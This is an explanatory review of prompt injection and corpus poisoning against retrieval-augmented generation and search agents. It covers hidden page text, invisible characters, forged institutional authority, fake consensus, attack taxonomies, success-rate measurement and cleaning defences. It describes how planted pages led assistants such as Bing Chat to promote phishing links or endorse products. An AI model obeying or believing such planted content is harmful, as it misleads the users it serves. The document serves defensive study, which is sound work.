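# Prompt injection in retrieval-augmented generation through hidden content and forged source credibility

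## How can text on a web page steer a language model's answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software answers a question by first fetching documents and placing them in the input of a large language model (LLM), a program that writes by predicting one word fragment after another. The model then composes its answer from those documents. AI search products work this way, as do many company assistants that answer from internal files. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced the name. It joined a text generator to a searchable store of documents and showed that replacing the store updates the system's knowledge.

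Anyone who can add a document to the store a language model retrieves from may be able to change its answers. On the open web, that means anyone who can publish a page. An attacker can hide text that human visitors never see but the software extracts and passes to the model. They can also forge the signs of a trustworthy source, for example by inventing an institute or by publishing several pages that agree and only appear to be independent.

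### From question to answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?". Most of the work happens before anyone asks it. The operator collects documents, perhaps a copy of Wikipedia. Software cuts them into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and stores the embeddings in an index. Passages with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) calls this preparation the offline phase.

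When the question arrives, a component called the retriever embeds it too and scores every passage against it. For a question Q and a passage T, the score is S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T)), where f and g are the programs that produce the embeddings and Sim measures how close two embeddings are. The score measures closeness of meaning and doesn't account for whether a passage is true or who wrote it. The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores, often five. Software then pastes them into the prompt beside the question, with an instruction to answer from this context. If a passage names Sam Altman as chief executive, the model answers "Sam Altman".

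*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) divides the same path into six stages, from the outside source to the delivered response. Xu, Zhang and colleagues observe in it that an attacker on this path does not need to alter the model or the user's prompt.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent as a loop in which the model, at each step, either issues web searches in its own words or stops and writes the answer. Each search returns a ranked list of results, each with a URL, a title, a snippet (the short summary shown under a search result) and usually the text extracted from the page. The model can read these before it searches again or answers. In the study's tests, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.4 searches per case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9.

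An agent on the open web must also choose which pages to inspect and whether to check a conflict between sources, as *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) points out. These choices can help or hurt an attacker, since a second search may turn up either a correction or another of the attacker's pages.

### Why labels do not separate instructions from data

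A language model receives the operator's system instructions, the user's question and the retrieved text as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Developers mark the parts with role tags, which label text as coming from the system, the user or a tool such as web search. They train models to give system text the most authority and to treat tool output as information, never as orders. But the tags are also tokens, and the model responds to them because of its training. No separate mechanism prevents it from treating text under one label as if it had another.

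*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately so that the text can never execute. David C sees no equivalent for language models, since inside them "there is only ever 'next token'", and concludes that nobody may ever be able to eliminate prompt injection in the same way.

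Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how role tags affect four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the text was the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then relabelled user messages from real conversations as tool output. The classifier still assigned the user role an average probability of 76 to 88 percent and the tool role at most 20 percent, so the style of the messages had more influence than the tag on how the model represented the speaker. Larger models may differ, and a model can misattribute a command internally and still not carry it out.

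### Commands and false claims

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) discussed examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. In the first, the prompt was an instruction to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to write something else, and GPT-3 followed the second instruction. This is direct prompt injection, in which the hostile text comes in through the user's own message.

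*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker targets an innocent user by planting instructions in material that the model will read later, such as a web page or an email. The attacker never accesses the user's session. David C gives the example of a recruiter's screening system that reads a CV in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve the application.

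The 2023 demonstrations covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, the GitHub Copilot coding assistant and mock applications built on OpenAI models. Planted text led Bing Chat to coax a user into giving a name, promote a phishing link and summarise search results wrongly. The text worked even when visitors to the page could not see it. Bing Chat also followed some instructions in a page even though its filters blocked the same instructions when a user typed them. These examples showed that the attack was possible, but the researchers reported no success rates. In the Bing Chat tests, they placed the text in a local page open in the browser, so no search engine had to find it. Planted text had a much weaker effect on Copilot when it was part of a larger program.

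A document can also change an answer without giving the model instructions. The payload, the part of the document meant to change the output, may be a false statement, such as a wrong name, an invented test result, or undeserved praise for a product. Training a model to ignore commands in retrieved text does not protect against this, because the model is supposed to use the information in that text.

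Chen and colleagues compared hidden commands with hidden false evidence, keeping the visible page and the hiding places the same. One version of the hidden text gave the agent a command, and the other presented supposed evidence in the third person. On Gemini 3 Flash, the command succeeded in one of 44 cases (2.3 percent) and the false evidence in eight of 44 (18.2 percent). This difference depends heavily on the model. Hidden commands failed every time on eleven of the thirteen models tested, but hidden evidence succeeded in at most two of 44 cases on any model other than Gemini 3 Flash.

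### The two conditions for an attack

Zou and colleagues turned planted claims into something researchers could measure. Their attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, say that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and adds a few texts to the document store. The attacker can neither read the other documents nor query the model. From this set-up they derived two conditions that each planted text has to meet:

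- **Retrieval:** the retriever must rank the text among the top k for the question.
- **Generation:** the text must lead the model to the attacker's answer once the model reads it.

The same two conditions apply to injected commands and to pages aimed at search agents. The search engine has to return such a page before the model can read it.

The experiment used 100 questions with single factual answers from each of three standard collections, whose document stores held about 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. The researchers planted five texts per question, and the retriever fetched five passages. The main result was a 90 percent success rate, meaning the share of questions to which the model gave the attacker's answer. When the attacker knew nothing about the retriever, the rate ranged from 88 to 99 percent across eight models (PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna).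 For GPT-4, it was 97, 93 and 92 percent in the three collections.

Five planted texts among millions can have a large effect because the model reads only the passages retrieved for the question. On Natural Questions, the smallest collection, planted texts made up 96 percent of the retrieved passages, or 4.8 of every five, so the model had almost no accurate text to weigh against them. The result shows how completely an attacker can succeed once planted texts dominate retrieval, but it is much weaker evidence of how a model behaves when good and bad sources arrive together.

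The comparison attacks show that retrieval and the text's effect on the model both matter. Texts built only to attract the retriever filled nearly every retrieval slot but changed 1 to 6 percent of answers. Texts optimised only to force an output never reached the model and succeeded 1 or 2 percent of the time. With PaLM 2 answering, injected commands succeeded 62 percent of the time on Natural Questions, against 97 percent for planted false claims, but the retriever also picked the commands less often. On HotpotQA, a second dataset, it picked both almost every time, and the gap narrowed to 93 against 99 percent. Much of the false claims' apparent advantage therefore came from retrieval.

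The first condition is hard to meet in practice. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary queries never retrieved injected text that had not been optimised for retrieval.

The models in the original experiment are old, and attack success rates vary widely among later ones. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports success in 46.7 percent of poisoning scenarios on GPT-5.3, 60 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3 percent on Llama 4. There were only 15 scenarios, so these rates represent seven, nine and fourteen successes, and small differences between models mean little. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested eight models from four vendors and also found that success depended strongly on the model, and that no single attack was strongest on all of them.

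### What an attack success rate counts

All these percentages are attack success rates (ASRs). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define an ASR as the fraction of attacks that a person or an automated system judged successful. The difficulty is in judging whether an attack succeeded, since the calculation itself is simple.

Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model's answer contains the attacker's answer verbatim. Chen and colleagues count endorsements, where the model presents the attacker's claim or product to the user as its own recommendation. A search agent can retrieve a manipulated page and remain unaffected. It can also ignore a command on the page but still recommend the product because of the page's invented evidence.

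An invented example shows how much the definitions can differ. A planted page contains a claim that a certain heater has won a safety award, a recommendation to buy it, and a command to add a particular link to the answer. Twenty people ask an assistant which heater to buy.

| What the answer contains | Answers | Obeys the command | Repeats the claim as fact | Endorses the heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
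| The award as fact, a recommendation and the link | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The award as fact and a recommendation | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The award as fact, but a different heater recommended | 6 | No | Yes | No |
| The award, with a warning that it looks false | 4 | No | No | No |
| No mention of the heater | 4 | No | No | No |
| **ASR** | **20** | **5%** | **60%** | **30%** |

A program that only searches the answers for the award's name would report 80 percent, because it would also count the four warnings.

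In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran 100 HotpotQA questions through Llama-3-8B-Instruct with one planted passage available for each. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 replies, but GPT-4o-mini judged that only 35 endorsed it and was unsure about nine. With a defence called TrustRAG switched on, the answer still appeared in 60 replies, while judged endorsements fell to 11, with ten unsure. Anyone who counted only how many replies contained the answer would have concluded that the defence did nothing.

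String matching is sometimes less misleading. Zou and colleagues checked their counts by hand on Natural Questions, and for the attacker without knowledge of the retriever, the human and string-matching figures were within five percentage points of each other. This is most likely because their models were given almost nothing except planted text. A model is unlikely to mention a claim and then dispute it if no other passage contradicts it.

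Chouldechova and colleagues say that attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate measures its own quantity accurately. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. They wrote about jailbreaking, in which users try to get forbidden output from a model. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reports that the jailbreaking field still lacks consensus on how to judge success.

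The point also applies to web content. Chen and colleagues report attack success rates from 0.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The drop from the 90 percent in the earlier experiment is weak evidence that models have become much safer, because the newer study counted product and service recommendations instead of matching strings, and its attacker controlled one to three of ten search results instead of nearly all the passages. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash is much better evidence of a difference in safety, because both models were tested with the same 44 questions, planted pages and judge.

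## How are these attacks classified?

A success rate also depends on which attacks a study includes, so researchers have tried to classify prompt injections, but they have not agreed on what to sort them by. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024) divides seventeen variants, gathered from papers, forums and social media posts, into ten classes. The six direct classes differ in how the user gets around the model's restrictions, and the four indirect classes differ in how the text reaches the model. Other researchers have since sorted attacks by goal, stage or the weakness in the model. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares 44 schemes, which contain 1,488 categories in total.

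An imagined case helps compare the main schemes. A web page selling a kettle has a visible byline that credits the text to a kitchen-safety institute that does not exist. The page also contains false praise for the kettle, which visitors cannot see but software extracts. This hidden text contains no command. A shopper asks an assistant which kettle to buy, and the assistant retrieves the page. The attack combines hidden content with forged authority, and a good scheme for studying that combination would have a label for each.

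### SearchGEO: the part of the search result that changes

Chen and colleagues call their test framework SearchGEO, after generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing pages so that AI-generated answers include them. An attacker can manipulate any part of a search result (URL, title, snippet or page text) or the set of results that the agent sees together. The researchers define five modes by the part that changes, while the user's question and the attacker's target claim stay the same:

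- Mode 1A, hidden page content: the attacker adds text that extraction picks up and leaves the visible page harmless. The hidden text is either a command or supposed evidence.
- Mode 1B, snippet–page divergence: the claim appears in the snippet, which the search engine takes from metadata the attacker controls, but the page text is neutral. This mode tests whether an agent relies on the summary without checking it against the page.
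- Mode 2A, forged authority: a single result looks institutional because of a plausible URL and title, invented credentials and academic formatting. The claim appears in both the snippet and the page.
- Mode 2B, synthetic consensus: several results that look like different kinds of source, such as an institution, a news site and a forum, support the claim without mentioning one another.
- Mode 3, authority with a citation chain: one page poses as the authority, a review cites it, and a forum post cites both.

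Modes 1A and 1B make up the machine level, where the software receives something different from what a visitor to the page sees. Modes 2A and 2B make up the trust-signal level. Mode 3 is the only one at the compound level. The researchers tested both versions of 1A and the other four modes on 44 questions, which gives 264 manipulated cases per model, plus 44 clean ones for comparison.

"Compound" in Mode 3 means that the attack combines credibility signals (authority, agreement and citations). None of its pages contains hidden text. Mode 3 had the highest average success rate of the five modes, but Chen and colleagues never tested hidden text and forged credibility together, so the result doesn't show whether either makes the other more effective.

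Synthetic consensus also needs several pages, but the researchers do not call it compound, because all the pages work in the same way, by appearing to agree independently. In mode 3 the pages depend on one another, and the test is whether the agent notices that the three supports have one origin. The distinction is sensible, although a real campaign could easily fall between the two modes, with some pages citing each other and others not.

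The researchers replaced only the top result out of ten for modes 1A, 1B and 2A, but the top three for 2B and 3. Comparing forged authority with a citation chain therefore means comparing one planted page with three, so some of the difference in results could come from the extra pages.

The levels also don't separate commands from claims. Trust-signal attacks never give the model an instruction, but neither does the evidence version of 1A. That version belongs to the machine level because of where the text is, but its wording resembles that of the trust-signal modes. Splitting 1A into two versions was a good decision because a single figure for "hidden text" would have mixed two different attacks.

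The kettle page combines features of the evidence version of mode 1A and of mode 2A, but fits neither definition exactly. Mode 1A requires the visible page to be harmless, which the false byline rules out. Mode 2A puts the claim in the snippet and page content along with the signs of authority, but here the praise is only in the hidden text. Using both labels as tags would describe the page well, although Chen and colleagues designed the modes as separate experimental conditions.

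### Nine labels for every attack

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give each attack nine labels. They observe that nobody can recognise an injection from its words alone. Suppose a document contains an instruction to send a report to a certain address. The instruction is material to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate order if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The researchers therefore classify the injected instruction together with the user's task and the system that reads it.

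The researchers include a dimension only if it makes a distinction that no other dimension covers and that affects which defences work. Each of the nine dimensions has two possible labels, which makes 512 combinations, and they wrote an example of each combination for an imaginary email assistant. The labels for the kettle page below assume that the hidden praise counts as an instruction to recommend the kettle.

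| Dimension | The two labels | Kettle page |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | The system's policy treats the source as untrusted, or as trusted | Untrusted |
| Fragmentation | One payload contains the whole attack, or several payloads each supply a part | One payload |
| Presentation visibility | Visible to the user, or hidden | Hidden |
| Instruction interpretability | A person could understand the text directly, or would have to decode or translate it | Directly |
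| Conditionality | Unconditional, or active only under a stated condition | Unconditional |
| Agent state modification | No lasting change to the agent, or a change to its memory, preferences or settings | No lasting change |
| Topic relation | Off the topic of the user's task, or on it | On topic |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content | Only content |
| Original-task completion | Disrupts the user's task, or preserves it | Disrupts |

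The last label is "disrupts" because the researchers include attacks that falsify an answer, even when the user does receive one.

The researchers treat visibility as a separate dimension and define it relative to a stated way of viewing the page, including any assistive technology. For example, an image's text description is hidden from someone looking at the page in a browser but visible to someone whose screen reader speaks it aloud. Visibility is also distinct from interpretability. A coded string in the middle of a page is visible although few people can read it, and a plain sentence in an undisplayed part of the page is hidden even though anyone who finds it can read it.

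The source label records how the system's own policy treats a source, not how respectable the source looks. For instance, a company assistant may trust email from colleagues and distrust email from outside. The kettle page stays untrusted despite its invented institute, unless the system grants trust based on bylines. In that case, the forgery would change the label to trusted. That would be useful to know about the system, but someone reading the labels still couldn't tell that the attacker had forged something.

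Chang and colleagues applied the scheme to six publicly documented attacks, one of which comes close to the combination in the kettle example. The attacker took a legitimate security skill (a file of instructions that an agent loads to do a particular job) from OpenAI's curated collection and added instructions in invisible characters. The attack's labels include both "trusted source" and "hidden". The attacker relied on the skill's existing good reputation, which differs from inventing an institute and requires a way to modify the trusted file.

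None of the nine dimensions covers the repetition in synthetic consensus, where an attacker adds pages that all make the same claim to make it more believable. "Several payloads" means that the attack needs complementary parts, such as one page that tells an agent to start a web server and another that tells it to make the server public. In synthetic consensus, each page makes the complete claim and could succeed alone.

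The scheme is most useful for identifying kinds of attack that nobody has tested. The researchers labelled nine collections of test attacks, and most of the attacks were visible, contained in one payload, easy to read and unconditional. Hidden attacks appeared mainly in a few specialised collections. Across all nine, 13 percent of the possible pairs of labels never occurred. Forged authority is also missing from this count because the scheme has no dimension for it.

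### PIAtlas: how the text acts on the model

PIAtlas, a taxonomy by Damianakis and Psounis, sorts injections only by how the attacker constructs the text. Damianakis and Psounis hold the attacker's request fixed (for example, that an email assistant send meeting notes to an outside address) and ask what else in the text the attacker could change to make the model comply. They identify six such elements, each tied to a decision the model makes before it acts.

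Attacks fall into six classes according to what the attacker changes: the instruction itself (F1, instruction manipulation), the apparent source of the text (F2, structural spoofing), how easily the text can be read on inspection (F3, obfuscation), the reason given for complying (F4, social engineering), the situation in which the model judges the request (F5, scenario framing) or the form of the response (F6, output coercion). These classes are divided into 34 techniques and 131 narrower variants. The researchers describe this six-part division as a simplified account of model behaviour and would add a class if they found attacks that worked in a seventh way. None of the 1,488 categories in earlier schemes required one. About half of those categories (709) concerned matters such as an attack's goals or delivery rather than its construction.

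The labels apply to stretches of text, so a page that uses two kinds of deception can have several. This works well for forged credibility. A claim of authority in ordinary prose, like the kettle page's byline, is social engineering. Faking authority by imitating the format of the conversation, for example with a false system label, is structural spoofing. The two may call for different defences. Developers can help prevent spoofing by separating system text from web text more strictly, but this won't reveal that an institute named in the prose doesn't exist.

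Hidden text is harder to classify. If the attacker hides the praise by changing how the page displays, PIAtlas has no label for the hiding, because Damianakis and Psounis treat display as part of delivery and leave delivery out. If the attacker uses invisible characters that reach the model's input, the same praise counts as obfuscation. The distinction makes some sense, since undisplayed text reaches the model as ordinary words, while invisible characters change what the model receives. But PIAtlas classifies the two pages differently even though they look the same to a shopper.

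Damianakis and Psounis mapped thirteen publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found that many of the attacks depended mainly on delivery, including how text was displayed. The taxonomy leaves out delivery, which is reasonable for researchers who want varied training examples but a poor choice for anyone studying hidden text.

PIAtlas provides some evidence that attackers combine obfuscation with social engineering. The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 4,663 attack templates from standard test collections and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant and could adapt to its defences. They then corrected the figures using a sample that one of them had labelled by hand. Obfuscation appeared in 5 percent of the standard templates and 63 percent of the competition templates, while social engineering appeared in 28 percent and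 59 percent. The two competition figures add up to 122 percent, so at least 22 percent of the competition templates must have contained both.

That overlap is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how often people combined hidden text with forged authority, because obfuscation also includes translation and rewording, and social engineering also includes urgency and emotional appeals. It also reflects what people tried and provides little evidence of what worked, since only about 2 percent of distinct submissions to this and a similar competition achieved their objective.

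### AttackEval: how a prompt gets past a filter

*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) sorts attacks into three groups by how they evade defences. Syntactic attacks work through the surface form of the text: direct override, role impersonation, obfuscation and instruction wrapping, which places the payload inside structured data. Contextual attacks exploit the order in which a model processes a conversation, by falsely signalling that a task is complete or splitting the payload across messages. Semantic or social attacks use emotional manipulation, flattery and promised rewards, threats, or a fictional frame. Each of the ten categories contains 25 prompts, all aimed at an assistant that should answer only questions about email. A separate scale describes four levels of defence, from none to a filter that analyses intent.

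No category in the scheme fits the kettle page. Obfuscation covers text in code or with altered characters, but the hidden praise is in plain English. Role impersonation means giving the model a new persona, while the false byline gives one to the source. The scheme is based on attacks that a user types into a chat, where nobody needs to choose between sources.

AttackEval also reports success rates for combined attacks, and anyone interested in combinations should treat them with caution. Wang counts a prompt as successful if it gets past the filter, whether or not the model then obeys it. The combined rates come from a formula:

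combined rate = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B) + bonus

P(A) and P(B) are the rates for the two attacks alone, and the bonus ranges from 0.04 to 0.14, with higher values for strategies Wang considers complementary. Obfuscation got through the strongest filter 76 percent of the time, and emotional manipulation 44 percent. For these two attacks combined, the formula gives 86.6 percent without the bonus and the reported 97.6 percent with it.

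The part of Wang's formula before the bonus is the probability that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds. A combined prompt gets only one attempt, and either half may expose it to the filter. If both halves had to get past the filter independently, the rate would be 0.76 × 0.44, or about 33 percent. The true rate could be anything, and only a test could establish it. Wang's formula always gives a higher rate than the stronger attack alone, so it assumes that combining attacks helps and doesn't demonstrate it.

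### Stages and risk lists

Xu and colleagues classify attacks on RAG by where in the process they happen. Their scheme, SLOT, stands for surface, layer, objective and target. An attacker can poison the knowledge source before retrieval (S1), interfere with retrieval (S2), exploit the retrieved text once the model reads it (S3) or extract private information from the document store (S4). Each surface has a matching layer of defence, from checks on the knowledge base (L1) to access control (L4). The objective is to make the system produce wrong content, fail to answer or leak data. The target is either a set of questions the attacker knows in advance or a broader range of future questions.

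An attack that touches several stages takes its main label from the earliest one. *PoisonedRAG*, the experiment with planted answers, is S1, while the 2023 work that introduced indirect prompt injection is S3, even though both involve planting text for a model to read. Of 64 attack papers, 42 have S1 as their main label and only one has S3. S3 is nearly empty mostly because of the coding rule, which puts several papers about planted commands in S1 because the attacker had to insert the text first. The imbalance between attacks and defences is more informative. The survey found four papers whose main defence works at the stage where the source is poisoned, compared with 42 attack papers.

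Under SLOT, the kettle page is an attack on the knowledge source that aims to produce wrong content. Its target is broad if the attacker hopes to influence anyone who asks about kettles. The labels would be the same if the praise were visible and the byline honest. Xu and colleagues classify both a toolkit for hiding payloads in files and *PoisonedRAG*, whose planted passages contain nothing hidden, as S1. Defenders can use SLOT to decide where to act, but they need other schemes to classify the means of deception.

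Companies are more likely to know the list from the OWASP GenAI Security Project, an open-source security community. OWASP (2026) ranks ten risks to applications that use language models, drawing on thousands of recorded incidents and expert opinion. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the top three as prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information, and agents with more power than they need. The other seven are misinformation, poisoned data or models, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, insecure suppliers, uncontrolled use of computing resources, exposure of hidden context, and careless handling of model output.

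The OWASP ranking reflects priority more than frequency. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a software vendor's summary, prompt injection stayed in first place even though it had dropped out of the top ten by raw number of incidents. Respan also says the entry covers text that is not visible in the rendered interface, so hidden text falls under prompt injection and has no label to separate it from visible text.

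The kettle page could belong to several OWASP categories. It is prompt injection if the hidden praise counts as an instruction, misinformation if the assistant repeats it, and perhaps a vector and embedding weakness if a company has loaded the page into its own document store. Chen and colleagues also drew on both the prompt-injection and misinformation entries when they wrote a defensive prompt for their search agents. OWASP addresses the two forms of deception most closely together in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the previous edition. There it advises operators to check their knowledge base for hidden codes and to accept data only from trusted and verified sources, but this advice doesn't give researchers a way to label an attack.

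### Can any scheme record both kinds of deception?

The table puts the kettle page through all six schemes.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Result for the kettle page | Label for hiding | Label for forged credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchGEO, Chen and colleagues | Manipulated part of the search results | Features of 1A (evidence) and 2A; no mode covers both | Yes | Yes, with separate modes for authority, consensus and citation chains |
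| Nine dimensions, Chang and colleagues | Instruction, user's task and system | Nine labels, including "untrusted source" and "hidden" | Yes | No |
| PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis | How the text acts on the model | Social engineering, plus obfuscation if the attacker used invisible characters | Only for some methods | Yes, for claims of authority |
| AttackEval, Wang | How the prompt evades a filter | No matching category | Only for encoded or altered text | No |
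| SLOT, Xu and colleagues | Stage, objective and target | Poisoned source, wrong content, future questions | No | No |
| OWASP Top 10, OWASP | Type of risk | Prompt injection, misinformation or both | No separate label | No |

PIAtlas and the nine dimensions were designed for injected instructions, but the kettle page contains only a false claim. Read strictly, both schemes would exclude it, which the table does not show. If the hidden text also asked the assistant to recommend the kettle, the page would clearly qualify, and its PIAtlas labels would also include instruction manipulation. A researcher who counts only instructions would therefore miss hidden evidence, which Chen and colleagues found more effective than hidden commands on Gemini 3 Flash.

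SearchGEO is the only scheme with a clear name for both kinds of deception, and its main limitation is easy to fix in theory. For every planted page, a researcher could record whether the payload is hidden from visitors and which credibility signals, if any, the attacker forged. They could use Chang and colleagues' visibility label for the first and Chen and colleagues' distinctions between authority, consensus and citation chains for the second.

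Under this classification, the SearchGEO experiment has two gaps. It tests hidden text on otherwise harmless pages and forged credibility on pages with nothing hidden, but never both on the same page. It also doesn't test pages that make the false claim openly without any forged signs of trust. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much the forged signals contribute to the success rate even for forged authority alone, because some models might have believed the claim anyway.

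## How is text hidden from readers but not from the model, and can it be removed?

A browser receives a web page as text mixed with markup, along with styling rules that control the text's size, colour, position and visibility. The browser applies these rules before a person sees the page. Most AI systems read the page through a text extractor, a program that keeps the words and discards the styling. The model therefore receives hidden text in the same form as visible text.

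For a small test reported in *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a mock council page about bin collections that contained six instructions to AI assistants, one in plain view and five hidden in different ways. The extractor passed on the visible instruction and three of the hidden ones as ordinary page text. It dropped the other two, which were in a comment and an image description, because it kept only the page's running text. Saxton's agents answered the question about the bins correctly and obeyed none of the instructions.

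Another extractor might have passed on a different set. *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark of these programs, reports that most extractors in production follow hand-written rules about markup and text density, because these are fast and reliable. Extractors built on language models take 36 to 237 times as long per page. The rules are good at finding an article among menus and adverts, but they can also mistake a dense block of hidden text for an article.

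Attackers can use five main kinds of carrier, all of which also have honest uses:

- **Undisplayed or off-screen elements:** designers use these for menus that open on a click, for example. Text that is technically on the page but too small, faint or covered up to notice has the same effect.
- **Accessibility labels and image descriptions:** these serve people who use screen readers.
- **Comments and metadata:** these include developers' notes, summaries written for search engines and information that the server sends along with the page.
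- **Invisible characters:** Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some with no visible shape. A few of them control how neighbouring letters join.
- **PDF text layers:** a PDF can contain text for searching and copying that differs from what appears on the page. Office files have similar places, such as speaker notes and hidden rows.

Because of these honest uses, hidden text is a weak sign of an attack. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million posts on GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code. After filtering out routine markers left by software, they found hidden text in 4.9 million posts (3.4 percent). Only 2,281 of their confirmed findings addressed an AI system, about one for every 2,150 posts with hidden text, and most of those were not attacks.

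### How well does cleaning work?

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured what happens when software cleans pages before a model reads them. Their benchmark, OpenRAG-Soc, contains 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts. The pages use five carriers: hidden elements (1,330 pages), off-screen elements (1,280), image descriptions (1,280), accessibility labels (980) and invisible characters (1,330). There are 3,090 visible variants and 3,110 hidden ones, and each page with a planted command has a harmless counterpart. The benchmark also includes about 200 PDFs and vector images for testing other formats.

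The experiment covered the whole RAG process. The retriever normally supplied five passages per question, and one of four open models wrote the answer: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B or Llama-3-70B. The researchers report using the same prompt throughout, which told the model not to follow instructions in retrieved text. "Undefended" in their results therefore means that nobody had cleaned the pages, but the model had still received this warning.

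They define the ASR as

ASR = (1/|Q|) × Σ I(q)

where Q is the set of questions, and I(q) is 1 if the model followed an injected instruction when answering question q and 0 if it did not. A program made that judgement using pattern matching and a small classifier. Guo and Wei compared it with human labels on 1,200 answers. Of the answers it flagged, 92 percent were real cases, and it found 89 percent of all real cases. The counts they print add up to 1,400 answers, an unexplained discrepancy, but they do give the same two rates.

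Guo and Wei tested three defences:

- **Sanitisation** deletes or neutralises hidden elements and risky attributes before the page enters the index, and keeps the visible text.
- **Unicode normalisation** replaces variant forms of a character with a standard form and strips out invisible characters.
- **Citation-gated answering** checks the output. Every sentence of the answer must cite a retrieved passage, and the system regenerates any sentence that doesn't.

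The table gives the ASR for each carrier, in percent.

| Carrier | Undefended | Sanitisation only | Normalisation only | All three defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 5.0 |
| Off-screen elements | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Image descriptions | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| Accessibility labels | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Invisible characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
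| **Average** | **24.9** | **13.1** | **21.3** | **4.7** |

The sanitiser deletes parts of the page that a visitor cannot see. It misses invisible characters because they sit inside visible text, so their rate hardly changes. Normalisation does not affect a sentence in a hidden element, whose ordinary letters are already in standard form. An operator who installed only one of the two cleaners would therefore leave at least one carrier almost untouched.

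Accessibility labels got past both. Guo and Wei do not explain why, but a likely reason is that developers wrote web sanitisers to stop hostile code from running in a browser, and a screen-reader label poses no such risk. Sanitisation also left a rate of about 10 percent on the carriers it was built for. Some of this may come from the visible variants, which a sanitiser is supposed to keep.

The citation gate seems to stop about half of the attacks that the two cleaners miss. In the table, the ASR averages about 10 percent with the better cleaner for each carrier, and it falls to 4.7 percent with all three defences together. This is a rough estimate, because Guo and Wei do not give an ASR for the two cleaners combined.

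The gate helps against commands because a sentence written to obey a command often has no passage to support it. But the model can support a false claim by citing the planted passage, and the gate will accept that citation. OpenRAG-Soc measures only whether models follow instructions, so its 4.7 percent figure cannot be extended to hidden false evidence. Sanitisation should work equally well on both, since it deletes hidden elements regardless of what their text means.

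### What does cleaning cost, and what gets through?

The cleaners add little delay. An undefended answer took a median of 1,005 milliseconds. Sanitisation added 31 milliseconds (3.1 percent) and normalisation about 5. For the slowest 5 percent of answers, sanitisation added at least 154 milliseconds, or 7.4 percent. With both cleaners on, the share of questions that the system could answer fell by 1.8 to 2.2 percentage points, and the ranking of useful pages became very slightly worse. Guo and Wei give no separate time for the citation gate, which probably takes longer than the cleaners whenever it has to regenerate a sentence. Having the model criticise and rewrite its answer lowered the ASR by another 0.6 points, but it also added 70 milliseconds and reduced answerability by 1.1 points, so the step is not worthwhile for most systems.

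Normalisation can harm legitimate text in ways that these figures may not capture. Some Indian scripts need invisible joining characters to display words correctly, and many emoji are made of several symbols joined by such a character. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, warns that stripping all these characters would damage legitimate text, and recommends that filters target the particular patterns that can encode messages. A narrower filter does less damage, but its designers must again know the attacker's method in advance.

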